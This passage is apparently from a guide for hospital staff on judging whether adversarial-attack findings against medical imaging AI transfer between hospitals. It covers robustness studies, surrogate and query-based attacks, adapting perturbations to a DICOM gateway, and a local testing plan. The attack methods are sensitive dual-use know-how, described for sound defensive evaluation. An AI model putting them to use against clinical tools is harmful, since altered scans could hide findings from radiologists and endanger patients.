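Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested whether a model's resistance to attack carries over between hospitals. They used CAMELYON17, a public collection of microscope images of lymph node tissue, and trained networks to recognize tumors in images from four hospitals. They then ran AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255 on images from those hospitals and from a fifth whose images were not used in training.

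The researchers trained the networks in three ways. The first was ordinary training. The second gave equal weight to each original image and a version of it altered by PGD. The third, TRADES, penalized a network when its answer changed between the original and the altered image. The last column of the table is the attack success rate, calculated from the two accuracies.

| Training | Test images from | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers flipped |
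|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Four training hospitals | 97.5% | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary | Unseen hospital | 93.6% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| With PGD | Four training hospitals | 95.3% | 83.3% | 13% |
| With PGD | Unseen hospital | 91.4% | 61.0% | 33% |
| TRADES | Four training hospitals | 93.6% | 85.9% | 8% |
| TRADES | Unseen hospital | 90.5% | 67.6% | 25% |

The attack flipped nearly all of the undefended network's correct answers at all five hospitals, so the weakness carried over. Much of the protection from PGD training was lost, and a hospital that bought the PGD-trained network expecting the 13% attack success rate would face a rate more than twice as high.

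Alhamoud and colleagues call the result promising. It is promising compared with an undefended network, because accuracy under attack at the unseen hospital rose from almost nothing to 61%. For a buyer, though, the relevant comparison is between that 61% and the figure the seller quotes.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the loss. At the unseen hospital, the PGD-trained network's accuracy was only 4 percentage points lower on unaltered images but 22 points lower under attack. Confirming that a tool reads normal X-rays about as well at hospital B as it did at hospital A therefore provides little evidence about whether the attack result carries over.

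The ranking of the two defenses was more stable than the amount of protection each gave. TRADES beat PGD training at the training hospitals and at the unseen one. The researchers also compared the two on four collections of non-medical images, at two budgets each, which made nine comparisons including CAMELYON17. In eight of them, the method that did better on the familiar images also did better on the unseen ones. In the ninth, the difference was within the variation between training runs. A study done elsewhere may therefore help B choose between two versions of a product even if neither version's success rate applies at B.

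However, two networks that resist attacks equally well on familiar kinds of image may differ widely on unseen kinds. Under attack, a PGD-trained network for pictures of everyday objects kept 52% accuracy on familiar kinds of image and 34% on unseen kinds. A PGD-trained network for wildlife photographs fell from 53% to 4%. The wildlife network had also become much worse at classifying unaltered photographs, so an ordinary test would have revealed a problem in that case.

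All the medical evidence here comes from one unseen hospital. The 61.0% accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, which measures how much the result varied when the researchers retrained the network, not how much it would vary at a sixth or seventh hospital.

### Why similar-looking images are not enough

Staff at hospital B might hope to predict whether a finding from hospital A carries over by checking whether their X-rays look like A's. Alhamoud and colleagues tested this idea on non-medical images, using a defense with a mathematical guarantee.

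The method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. The answer cannot change as long as the total alteration stays below a certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that give the most common answer, and p_B is the share that give the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. If the model is less sure on another hospital's image, with shares of 70% and 30%, the radius shrinks to 0.13. The radius limits the change to the whole image, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, even a radius of 0.32 allows an evenly spread change of only about 0.0014 per pixel.

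The guarantee is valid for an image from any hospital, because the formula uses only the model's answers on copies of that image. But the radius may be smaller at a new hospital, and the answer it protects may be wrong. In the non-medical tests, the average radius for pixel changes was about 6% smaller on unseen kinds of image. The researchers report that on CAMELYON17, certified accuracy fell four times as much at the unseen hospital as it did in those tests, and they call the drop concerning.

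To test the role of similarity, researchers used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They trained models on three styles, tested them on the fourth, and measured how much the fourth differed from the others. Photographs differed most, yet the protection carried over best to them. The average certified radius against shifting the image was slightly larger on photographs than on the training styles.

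One likely reason is that the researchers started with a network already trained on millions of photographs, so the unseen style was not really new to it. With only four styles, the test can't rule out that similarity matters among X-rays. It does show that relying on a similarity score can lead to the wrong conclusion, so B's staff shouldn't treat one as proof that a finding applies to them.

### What an attacker at another hospital could copy

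Black-box attacks weaken as the surrogate model becomes less like the target. The researchers at hospital A may have had training images that an intruder at hospital B could not get, so the attack may be weaker at hospital B.

Bortsova and colleagues compared surrogates for models that detect diabetic eye disease, as well as for chest X-ray models. They randomly split a public image collection by patient into two halves of about 39,000 images each and trained the target model on one half. The target's AUC was 0.86 before the attack. The table shows its AUC under attack with different surrogates.

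| Surrogate's training images | Same network design as target | Different design |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own images | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| The other half of the collection | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Half of that other half | 0.75 | 0.80 |

An attacker with different and fewer images did much less damage. On tissue images, training the surrogate on different images also weakened the attack, but halving its training set made almost no further difference. How much to lower a risk estimate therefore has to be worked out separately for each kind of image.

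The random split gave both halves the same mix of cameras, clinics and patients, so they do not represent two hospitals. Images from another hospital would differ in all three. Attacks built on a surrogate trained on such images might well transfer less, but the experiment did not test this.

Starting the target and the surrogate from the same pretrained network can make up for missing data. Many developers start a medical model from a network already trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, rather than from random values. When the target and the surrogate both started this way and had the same design and training images, the attack on the eye model lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, so the model scored practically every healthy eye as more likely to be diseased than every diseased one. When the two had different designs, the AUC still fell to 0.24.

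The effect was also strong without shared medical images. Bortsova and colleagues trained one target on only about 3,900 eye images and a surrogate on 39,000 images of other patients. When both models had the same design and were pretrained on ImageNet, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. When both started from random values, the target's AUC barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, though its performance was already poor before the attack, which left little room for a drop.

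The attack was weaker if only one of the two models was pre-trained on ImageNet. Pre-training had not improved the models on tissue images, and there it made the attack less effective in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that a model that gains more from pre-training retains more from the ImageNet photographs, and so has more in common with other models that started the same way.

Private training images protect hospital B's tool less if the manufacturer began with a public network, because an intruder can download the same network. B's staff can ask the manufacturer which starting network it used, and ask the researchers at hospital A which images and starting network they used for their surrogate. If the researchers used the manufacturer's own images, their 60% figure is probably too high for an intruder who has none of those images.

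### Ordinary accuracy changes between hospitals too

Models can perform differently at a new hospital even without an attack. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained separate networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The NIH network had an AUC of 0.75 on new NIH patients and 0.70 at Mount Sinai. The Mount Sinai network had an AUC of 0.80 at Mount Sinai and 0.72 at NIH.

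A third neural network, trained on X-rays from both hospitals, looked far better when tested on new patients from the two together, with an AUC of 0.93. On X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network, its AUC was 0.82. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the apparent improvement came from pooling the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1% of the NIH ones, so a model could score well by recognizing the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.86. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. The pooled network had AUCs of only 0.81 and 0.73 when tested on each hospital's patients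 separately, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital.

Pooling results from several hospitals can also mislead in an attack study. If an attack flips 90% of correct answers at one hospital and 10% at another, and each hospital contributes the same number of correct answers, the pooled rate will be 50%, which doesn't describe either hospital. B's staff should ask for each hospital's results separately.

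Sepsis models show similar changes on a larger scale. Epic Systems, which makes patient record software, supplies a sepsis model to hundreds of US hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an independent test of the first version at the University of Michigan's hospital found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same version with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

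Part of that gap comes from how sepsis was defined. One of the Michigan researchers explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, that his team and Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently. Attack success rates from two hospitals are just as hard to compare if the hospitals define success differently.

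A hospital's patient mix may affect how well a model works there. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals in one network. The first version of the Epic model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. The study suggests that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients.

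The second version of the sepsis model performs better, but still unevenly. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
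| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False alarms among visits without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Nobody attacked the model in this study, but an attack's success could vary with the alert threshold. To silence an alert for a patient with a score of 40, an attacker would have to lower the score by more than 26 points at Michigan but by more than 3 at Emory. The four systems had each retrained the model on their own past patients, so a score of 40 may not mean quite the same thing at each. Retraining also makes it harder to apply a finding from one hospital to another, because hospitals that use a product with the same name and version number may be running different models.

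The last row of the table concerns workflow. The model's scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. That left 70 of every 100 sepsis cases at Michigan and 90 at Emory. The model could have caught 60% of these, or about 42 at Michigan and 54 at Emory. An attack that suppressed every alert would hide more patients at Emory because staff there get blood counts back in time more often.

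A finding from one hospital may not hold in another department of that hospital, or in the same hospital later. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments of one institution and found that 95% of the clinical variables had a statistical association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Differences in the number of patients may explain part of this, since an association is harder to establish in a small group. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a chest X-ray model for COVID-19 that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second, mostly later set from the same institution.

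### Adjusting the 60% for hospital B

Some mismatches can be corrected with arithmetic. Suppose the researchers at A confirm that their 60% refers to collapsed lungs and also report it by size. The attack hid 70% of the small ones, which made up 80% of the detected cases, and 20% of the large ones:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60

If only 30% of the collapsed lungs that the tool detects at B are small, the expected rate is

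0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.35

This would reduce the earlier estimate of affected patients from 6 to between 3 and 4. The correction assumes that the attack works equally well at both hospitals on small collapsed lungs, and equally well at both on large ones. That may not hold if the hospitals use different scanners.

Other mismatches may change the rate by an unknown amount, though B's staff can sometimes guess the direction. If A's attacker had a copy of the tool and B's intruder would have to build a surrogate, the rate at B is probably lower. A new model version could raise or lower the rate. An attack prepared on the old version may transfer poorly to the new one, but the new version may be just as vulnerable to an attacker who has a copy of it. B's staff can't multiply such guesses together and treat the product as a measurement.

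How much this matters depends on the decision. To decide whether the gateway needs protection, B's staff only need to know that the weakness exists. They have good reason to assume it exists unless the manufacturer can show that the installed version withstands a strong attack. To estimate how many patients an attack would affect, they need to measure how often it succeeds on their own X-rays and record how their radiologists respond.

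A white-box result from hospital A may understate the worst case for hospital B, because B's images are different. On CAMELYON17, AutoAttack had full access to the PGD-trained network at every hospital, but it succeeded far more often at the hospital left out of training.

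## Testing the model locally before relying on the finding

Hospital B's staff can estimate how the 60% figure would change under stated assumptions, but to measure the change they have to test attacks on the installed tool using their own X-rays. Before they start, they write down which results would lead them to accept, restrict or reject the tool, because it is tempting to relax a limit after seeing a result just above it.

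| Step | What it can show | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the model version and settings | Whether all later results describe the same tool | The same X-ray gets a different score on another day |
| 2. Measure ordinary performance by scanner and patient group | Where the tool is unreliable without an attack | One group's sensitivity is far below the average |
| 3. Reproduce the published attack | Whether the 60% is repeatable, and what it becomes on B's X-rays | The attack falls well short of 60% even on A's X-rays |
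| 4. Adapt the attack to B's image processing | Whether B's software only appears to protect the tool | The success rate jumps after the adaptation |
| 5. Try stronger attackers and more realistic ones | The worst case, and the rate for the people in B's threat model | A stronger attack does worse than a weaker one |
| 6. Run the whole workflow with radiologists | How often a wrong output delays or changes care | Nobody notices a missing alert |
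| 7. Compare the results with the limits | Whether the evidence is good enough for a decision | The margin of error includes the limit |

### The version and its ordinary performance

The record for step 1 covers the version number, the alert threshold, the gateway's image settings and the software on each X-ray machine. If B holds the model file, its IT staff can also compute a hash, a short code that changes when anything in the file changes. If the tool runs in the manufacturer's cloud, B's staff can't do this, but they can submit the same 200 reference X-rays at the start and end of testing and compare the scores. A difference means the manufacturer has changed something or the tool's scores vary at random, and submitting one X-ray several times in a row will usually show which.

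If hospital A tested an older version of the model than hospital B uses, B's staff should ask the manufacturer for a copy of the older version. Without it, they could not tell whether a different result came from the new version or from a mistake in repeating the test.

The average detection rate in step 2 can hide poor performance on one group. Suppose B tests the tool on 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 240 from fixed machines and 60 from portable ones used at the bedside. The tool detects 228 of the fixed-machine cases (95%) and 42 of the portable ones (70%), which gives 90% overall. Bedside patients are often the sickest, and the tool misses 30% of their collapsed lungs even without an attack, so B's staff would need to solve that problem first.

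### How many X-rays the test needs

A success rate measured on a sample has a margin of error. The Wilson interval, a standard method for shares, gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of attacked X-rays, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When the attack causes no flips, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit. For example, if the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no flips in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate above 1% is unlikely.

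| Result | True rates compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 30 flips in 100 | 22–40% |
| 120 flips in 400 | 26–35% |
| No flips in 30 | Up to about 10% |
| No flips in 300 | Up to about 1% |

Quadrupling the number of X-rays only halves the width of the interval. A sample of 100 X-rays is enough to show that B's rate is well below 60%, but not to tell 30% from 35%.

The 1% limit applies only to the attack that B's staff ran. If all 300 attempts used FGSM, PGD might still succeed every time.

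Finding enough collapsed lungs is harder than attacking them. At B, 2% of chest X-rays show one and the tool detects 90% of those, so 300 detected cases require

300 / (0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 16,700 unselected X-rays

That is ten months of B's work. Staff can instead search past radiology reports for about 334 confirmed cases of collapsed lung, of which the tool should detect 300. To test for false alarms, they can add 334 randomly chosen X-rays without a collapsed lung. They should take only one X-ray per patient, because the interval treats every image as independent.

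Sampling in this way distorts any figure that combines sick and healthy patients. Suppose the attack hides 30% of the detected collapsed lungs and turns 10% of the correct all-clears into false alarms. The overall success rate is 20% in a test set with equal numbers of each, but about 10% among B's actual patients, because far more of them are healthy than sick. B's staff should therefore report the two rates separately.

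A search of past reports will also miss the hardest cases, because the reports contain only the collapsed lungs that a radiologist noticed. Some of the X-rays it finds will have been taken after treatment and show a chest tube, and the tool may be reacting to the tube instead of the trapped air. Staff should therefore pick the first X-ray taken before treatment.

A bigger study at hospital A would not remove the need for local testing. Ghamizi and colleagues attacked 5,120 X-rays from each collection, enough to keep the sampling error below 1.5 percentage points, but one model's robust accuracy varied about tenfold between collections.

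### Repeating the published attack

To reproduce the 60%, B's staff need A's code, settings and X-rays. They first run the attack on A's X-rays. If the true rate is 60%, an attack on 100 correctly sorted images should usually flip between 50 and 70. If it flips only 25, B's staff may have set up the attack wrongly, their tool may differ from A's, or A's result may not be repeatable. They need to find out which before testing B's own X-rays, because any of the three could also explain a low rate there.

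Once the attack works on A's images, they run it unchanged on B's. Suppose it makes the tool miss 30 of 100 collapsed lungs it had detected. The tool and the attack are the same, so the difference from A's result most likely comes from the X-rays.

They also shuffle the pixels of each perturbation and submit the image with the shuffled version, the control that Bortsova and colleagues used. If the shuffled perturbations flip nearly as many answers as the originals, the tool is sensitive to poor image quality in general and the attack adds little. The control matters most when the perturbation is large. On retinal photographs, shuffled FGSM perturbations barely changed the AUC at a budget of 0.01, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 at 0.03.

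### Fitting the attack to the hospital's own image processing

Researchers usually attack the small, prepared image that enters the model, but an intruder at B's gateway would handle the full-size DICOM file. B's staff therefore save each altered X-ray as a DICOM file, send it through a copy of the gateway and record the resulting score.

Some perturbations are lost before they reach the model because image files store brightness in whole numbers. Ma and colleagues fooled chest X-ray models with changes of only 0.3/255 of the brightness range. In a file with 256 brightness levels, that is 0.3 of a level and rounds to zero, but in a file with 4,096 levels it is about five levels and remains. Shrinking, cropping and compression can also remove perturbations.

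Suppose the attack's success rate at B falls from 30% to 5% once the images pass through the gateway. B's staff then rewrite the attack to account for the gateway's processing when calculating the perturbation. If the rate climbs back to 28%, it had dropped because the first attack was badly fitted to the gateway, and an intruder who studied the gateway could match that rate. If it stays at 5% after several serious attempts, the processing may offer some protection, though a better attack could still defeat it.

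### Stronger attackers and more realistic ones

To see how bad the result could get, B's staff can simulate a stronger attacker with full access to the model by running PGD with more steps and then AutoAttack. They can also simulate a more realistic attacker to estimate how often an attack by someone in B's threat model would succeed. This might be an intruder at the gateway who has to build a surrogate model from the X-rays and results that pass through it.

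Bortsova and colleagues suggest that when a company or an outside organization privately tests a closed product, testing likely attacks may be more informative than testing the worst case. B's staff need the success rate of likely attacks to estimate how many patients an attack would affect. They should still test the worst case if they can, because an intruder who obtained the model file would no longer need a surrogate model.

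The budget should match how much each attacker can alter an image without being caught. In the chest X-rays that Bortsova and colleagues altered, a budget of 0.01 left a faint visible trace. Someone at the X-ray machine has to stay near that level, but the gateway intruder can go higher, so B's staff should test several budgets. They should also use more than one attack method. As Bortsova and colleagues raised the budget from 0.005 to 0.03, the AUC under PGD fell steadily from 0.65 to 0.45. Under FGSM it fell from 0.61 to 0.51 at 0.02 and then stopped falling, so a test that used only FGSM would have missed part of the damage.

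The number of steps needs checking again at each budget. Ghamizi and colleagues found that going from 5 steps to 50 made little difference at a budget of 0.5/255. At 4/255, even 25 steps seemed too few.

### The whole route, with radiologists

Testing the model by itself leaves out the steps before and after it. The review *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology* describes a similar distinction made by the College of American Pathologists. Verification is a technical check on selected data under controlled conditions. Validation tests the complete process where the hospital will use it, with the hospital's own patients, scanners and image compression.

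An attack test has to run on an isolated copy of the systems where the hospital will use the model. B's IT staff build a second router, gateway, archive and worklist with no connection to the live systems, so that no altered X-ray can end up in a real patient's record. They replace the patients' names with invented ones and mark every file as test material.

Sending altered X-rays along this route can reveal things that testing the model alone cannot. The gateway might reject the altered files, so the attack would fail even if the model is vulnerable. Or the attack might succeed and leave nothing in the system's logs that would prompt an investigation.

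Radiologists then read from the test worklist at their normal pace. They know they are taking part in a test, but they aren't told which X-rays matter or what has gone wrong, because a warning would make them more careful than usual. Suppose the worklist contains 60 X-rays that show a collapsed lung but have no alert, mixed with ordinary X-rays. A second group of radiologists reads the same 60 with the alerts in place. B's staff have decided beforehand that a diagnosis more than an hour late counts as delayed.

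If the second group reads all 60 in time and the first group misses or delays 12, the share not caught is 20%. This would replace the invented 20% in the earlier estimate of affected patients. But 12 of 60 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 12% to 32%, and the range should be even wider if only a few radiologists took part, because one slow reader could account for most of the delays.

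### Comparing the results with the limits

Suppose B's staff decided at the outset that an attack on 50 detected collapsed lungs should affect no more than 5 patients. After enlarging the attack test, they have 120 flips in 400 and, from the radiologists, 12 late or missed diagnoses in 60. The best estimate is

50 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 3 patients

If both shares are at the top of their ranges, the result is 50 × 0.35 × 0.32, or 5.6. Both are unlikely to be that high at once, but B's staff cannot rule out a result above the limit, so the test is inconclusive.

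More readings by radiologists would help most. If they missed or delayed 48 of 240, the top of that range would drop to 26% and the cautious estimate to about 4.5 patients. Attacking more X-rays would help less, because the cautious estimate would still be 4.8 patients even if B's staff knew that the attack's success rate was exactly 30%.

The written record should contain the same five parts as any risk finding (version, data, threat model, measure and value), along with the limits and the date B set them. It should also list the attacks that failed, so that a later tester knows what B has already tried.

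### When the manufacturer restricts testing

Many hospitals will not get the model file. The table shows what B's staff could still do.

| Access | Possible test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the model | All seven steps | Attacks that nobody has tried or invented |
| Queries only | Attacks built on a surrogate or by trial and error | The worst case, if these attacks fail |
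| Tests by the manufacturer only | The manufacturer attacks the tool on B's X-rays | How hard the manufacturer tried |
| No testing allowed | Workflow test with alerts removed by hand | How often any attack on the model succeeds |

With query access, B's staff can submit their own X-rays, record the scores and train a surrogate on the pairs. B takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, which may be enough. When Bortsova and colleagues cut their surrogate's training set from about 43,000 chest X-rays to roughly half that, the attack weakened only slightly. The target's AUC under attack rose from 0.56 to 0.59 when the two models shared a design, and from 0.65 to 0.69 when they did not. Those surrogates were trained on the collection's disease labels, so the figures are only a rough guide for a surrogate trained on a product's scores.

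An attack developed on a surrogate proves that the tool has a weakness if it succeeds, but a failure could mean either that the tool is robust or that the surrogate is a poor imitation. B's staff can help determine which by checking how closely the surrogate's scores match the tool's on X-rays that the surrogate was not trained on. If the match is poor, they should not report the failed attack as evidence that the tool is robust.

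They can also attack without a surrogate, by changing an X-ray slightly, checking the score and keeping the changes that move it toward the wrong result. This takes many queries. If an attack needs 1,000 queries and each takes three minutes, one X-ray takes 50 hours unless B can submit several at once. The attack takes even longer if the tool returns only "flag" or "no flag", because each answer provides less information. The manufacturer may also limit the number of queries or charge for them.

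If the manufacturer runs the test, B supplies X-rays without patient identities and specifies the attacks and budgets. The manufacturer returns the altered images with the scores before and after alteration. B's staff can confirm the successful attacks by submitting those images to their own installed tool, but they cannot directly check the failed ones, and the manufacturer has an interest in reporting many failures. B's staff can ask the manufacturer to include an attack that doesn't use gradients, results for increasing numbers of steps, and a run at a budget of 0.5, at which a working attack must succeed. An independent tester bound by a confidentiality agreement would be better if both sides accept one.

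Even under a ban on testing, B's staff can reproduce the result of a successful attack at the gateway, where the radiologist sees a clean X-ray with no alert. They can do this by removing the alert in the isolated copy, without attacking the model. They can then assume that every attack on the tool succeeds. With 20% not caught, 10 patients would be affected, the same number as if the priority were deleted from the HL7 message. If B can accept that number, it does not need to know the exact success rate. B can also check its methods on a freely available chest X-ray model, but the success rate from that test would not apply to the product.

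B has most influence over these restrictions before it signs the contract. Its staff can ask for:

- permission to attack the tool in an isolated copy, themselves or through an outside tester, including by training a surrogate, which a ban on reverse engineering might otherwise cover
- enough queries for the planned sample
- notice before each new version, and access to the old one until B has tested its replacement
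- the results of the manufacturer's own attack tests
- the right to share findings with other hospitals that use the tool

A manufacturer has a legitimate reason to keep some details private. Bortsova and colleagues advise developers not to publish the network design, starting weights or training data details, because these help an attacker build a good surrogate. But they also advise against keeping evaluation methods and data secret. Under a confidentiality agreement, the manufacturer can give B the details it needs without making them public.

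### One outside test or repeated local ones

The local test is expensive, and a hospital might prefer to rely on external validation, in which researchers test a finished model on patients from outside the place where it was developed. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue against this. Real-world studies of a model's usefulness are supposed to follow external validation but seldom do, so one or two outside datasets become the final test. Researchers often choose those datasets because they are available, whether or not they resemble the patients hospitals will use the model on.

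Some models also use information about how a hospital works, such as how it delivers care. Youssef and colleagues say that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible, given how much patients, treatment and record-keeping differ. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, because patients and measurement methods vary between places and change over time.

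Youssef and colleagues propose that every hospital test a model before using it and periodically afterward. The hospital first tests the model on past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, recording its outputs without showing them to staff, and compares those outputs with each patient's eventual diagnosis. The hospital can use the same data to adjust the model to its own patients.

Their argument concerns ordinary performance, but the case for local testing is at least as strong for attacks, because in the lymph node study protection against AutoAttack dropped far more at the unseen hospital than ordinary accuracy did. Two parts of the proposal need changing. Probably nobody will attack the tool while it runs in silent mode, so B's staff would have to make altered copies of the X-rays and submit those as well. Adjusting the model also creates a new version, and the attack results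 for the old one may not apply to it.

Silent mode also cannot show how clinicians respond to a model, because they do not see its outputs. Youssef and colleagues say that one advantage of local validation is that it accounts for these responses, but that requires a later test with people, such as step 6.

#### Cost and small hospitals

Youssef and colleagues compare the two approaches on five points and prefer local validation on each, but they do not compare costs. Scientific American reports that Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. It also quotes Nigam Shah of Stanford Health Care, a co-author of the 2023 article, asking whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

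*Development and validation of artificial intelligence models for early detection*, a study of infections after surgery, reports that updating a model with local data significantly improved its performance at two university hospitals. But it adds that each site needs many patient records, a lot of manual work to prepare them, and monitoring afterward.

A research brief from the University of Minnesota reports that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to run these checks, while poorer ones tended to buy models off the shelf. The checks concern ordinary performance, and testing against attacks requires even scarcer skills. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, a review of published studies, lists shortages of staff, equipment, funding and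 patient data.

The shortage of patients would remain even with more money. A hospital that takes 2,000 chest X-rays a year would see about 40 collapsed lungs, of which the tool would detect 36. The hospital would need more than eight years to collect 300 detected cases. If an attack failed on all 36 from one year, its true success rate could still be as high as 8%.

Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, accept that local validation may be statistically impossible for rare conditions, but do not think this justifies going back to general tests. They suggest that similar hospitals pool their validation data, that manufacturers supply ready-made tools for local testing, and that hospitals use AI only for common cases on which it has been well tested. They also question whether a hospital should use a model it cannot afford to evaluate safely. *A Nationwide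 Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposes a public-private network of shared laboratories to evaluate health AI.

Hospitals could pool their cases to measure the attack's success rate if they used the same model version, threshold and image processing. Ten small hospitals could then collect 360 detected cases in a year, though they would still have to report each hospital's results separately. A shared laboratory could run the difficult attacks in steps 3 to 5, but it has no access to each hospital's gateway or radiologists.

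A small hospital can also test whether the attack works at all, which takes fewer cases than measuring how often it works. If the true success rate is 30%, an attack on ten detected cases has a 97% chance of flipping at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰). One flipped case is enough to show that the weakness exists and the gateway needs protection, though ten cases are far too few to estimate the success rate well.

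### AI agents as security testers

Software agents could reduce the cost of the technical steps. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (July 2026), Michael Eniolade tested three commercial AI models as agents, giving each a trained clinical model, patient data and a written description of four tests. Each agent had to write the code, run it and file a report without human help. Each attempted six versions of the task three times, for 54 runs in total.

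Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 runs correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11. Five of GPT-4o's other runs ended without a report, one produced an empty file, and one contained an arithmetic error. The Wilson interval for GPT-4o's completion rate is 39% to 80%. Even 18 correct runs out of 18 are compatible with a true completion rate as low as 82%, and the runs covered only six tasks. Together, the 54 runs cost about $47, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took roughly 25 minutes to do the six tasks once.

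The agents followed instructions and did not have to decide which attacks suited the model. Eniolade also used only tabular models, which predict from a table of measurements. Three tasks concerned breast tumors described by 30 features, and three concerned deaths in intensive care, predicted from eight features. None involved an image or a neural network, and he notes that the task would need changes before it could test one. The result is therefore weak evidence that an agent could test B's X-ray tool.

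The agents summarized their results in a Security Posture Score from 0 to 100:

100 × (0.35 × F + 0.25 × M + 0.20 × C + 0.20 × B)

F measures resistance to FGSM, M measures resistance to membership inference, and C measures how well the predicted risks match actual outcomes. B measures how far a patient's data must move toward the data of a patient with the opposite result before the prediction changes. A score of 80 or more means the model is ready for use. The weights come from an earlier preprint by Eniolade, and nobody has independently validated them.

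A model can pass on this scale even if an attack makes it useless. F equals 1 minus the fall in AUC, so a model whose AUC drops from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, no better than guessing, still has an F of 0.5. (The paper describes such a model as scoring near 0, which does not match its formula.) With full marks on the other three parts, its total is 82.5, above the threshold for use. A hospital should look at the four parts separately and set a limit for each.

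A high score on one part can mislead as well. Two of the six models got a perfect F, but the agents had built the attack on a simple surrogate of a different type. Eniolade acknowledges that his test cannot show whether the models were robust or the surrogate was too weak to find a harmful change. Every agent that followed the instructions would have reported the same perfect score, so agreement between agents would not have exposed the problem.

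## Choosing safeguards, assigning responsibility and deciding when to test again

Suppose hospital B's staff extend the reading test to 240 cases of collapsed lung read without alerts, and radiologists miss or delay 48 of them. The cautious estimate for the perturbation attack is then about 4.5 patients, within the limit of 5. But deleting the priority from the HL7 messages of the same 50 patients would still affect 10, so the attack test result alone isn't enough for B to accept the tool.

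### Four possible decisions

B's staff can deploy the tool, deploy it with limits, withhold it, or ask the manufacturer for evidence.

Given the results above, the sensible choice is to deploy the tool with limits. Suppose radiologists read 36 of the 48 X-rays late and missed the collapsed lung in the other 12. B could require a radiologist to open every chest X-ray within an hour, whether or not the tool flags it. This would remove the 36 delays, because B counts a diagnosis as delayed only when it comes more than an hour late. The 12 missed cases would remain, which is 5% of the 240, though the true share could be as high as 8.5%. Deleting all 50 alerts would then affect two or three patients, or 4.3 if the share is 8.5%. Both figures are below the limit whichever attack the intruder uses, so the model's attack success rate no longer affects the decision.

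The rule would require B to have a radiologist available at night. Staff would also have to repeat the reading test with the rule in force, because hurried radiologists might miss more. They would not use the tool on bedside X-rays until the manufacturer improves it, because it missed 30% of the collapsed lungs on those X-rays even without an attack.

B could deploy the tool without limits if its radiologists had missed or delayed only 6 of the 240. On a cautious estimate, the true share would then be at most about 5.3%, so deleting 50 alerts would affect fewer than 3 patients. However, the tool would also help few patients at B, because radiologists would already find almost every collapsed lung in time without an alert.

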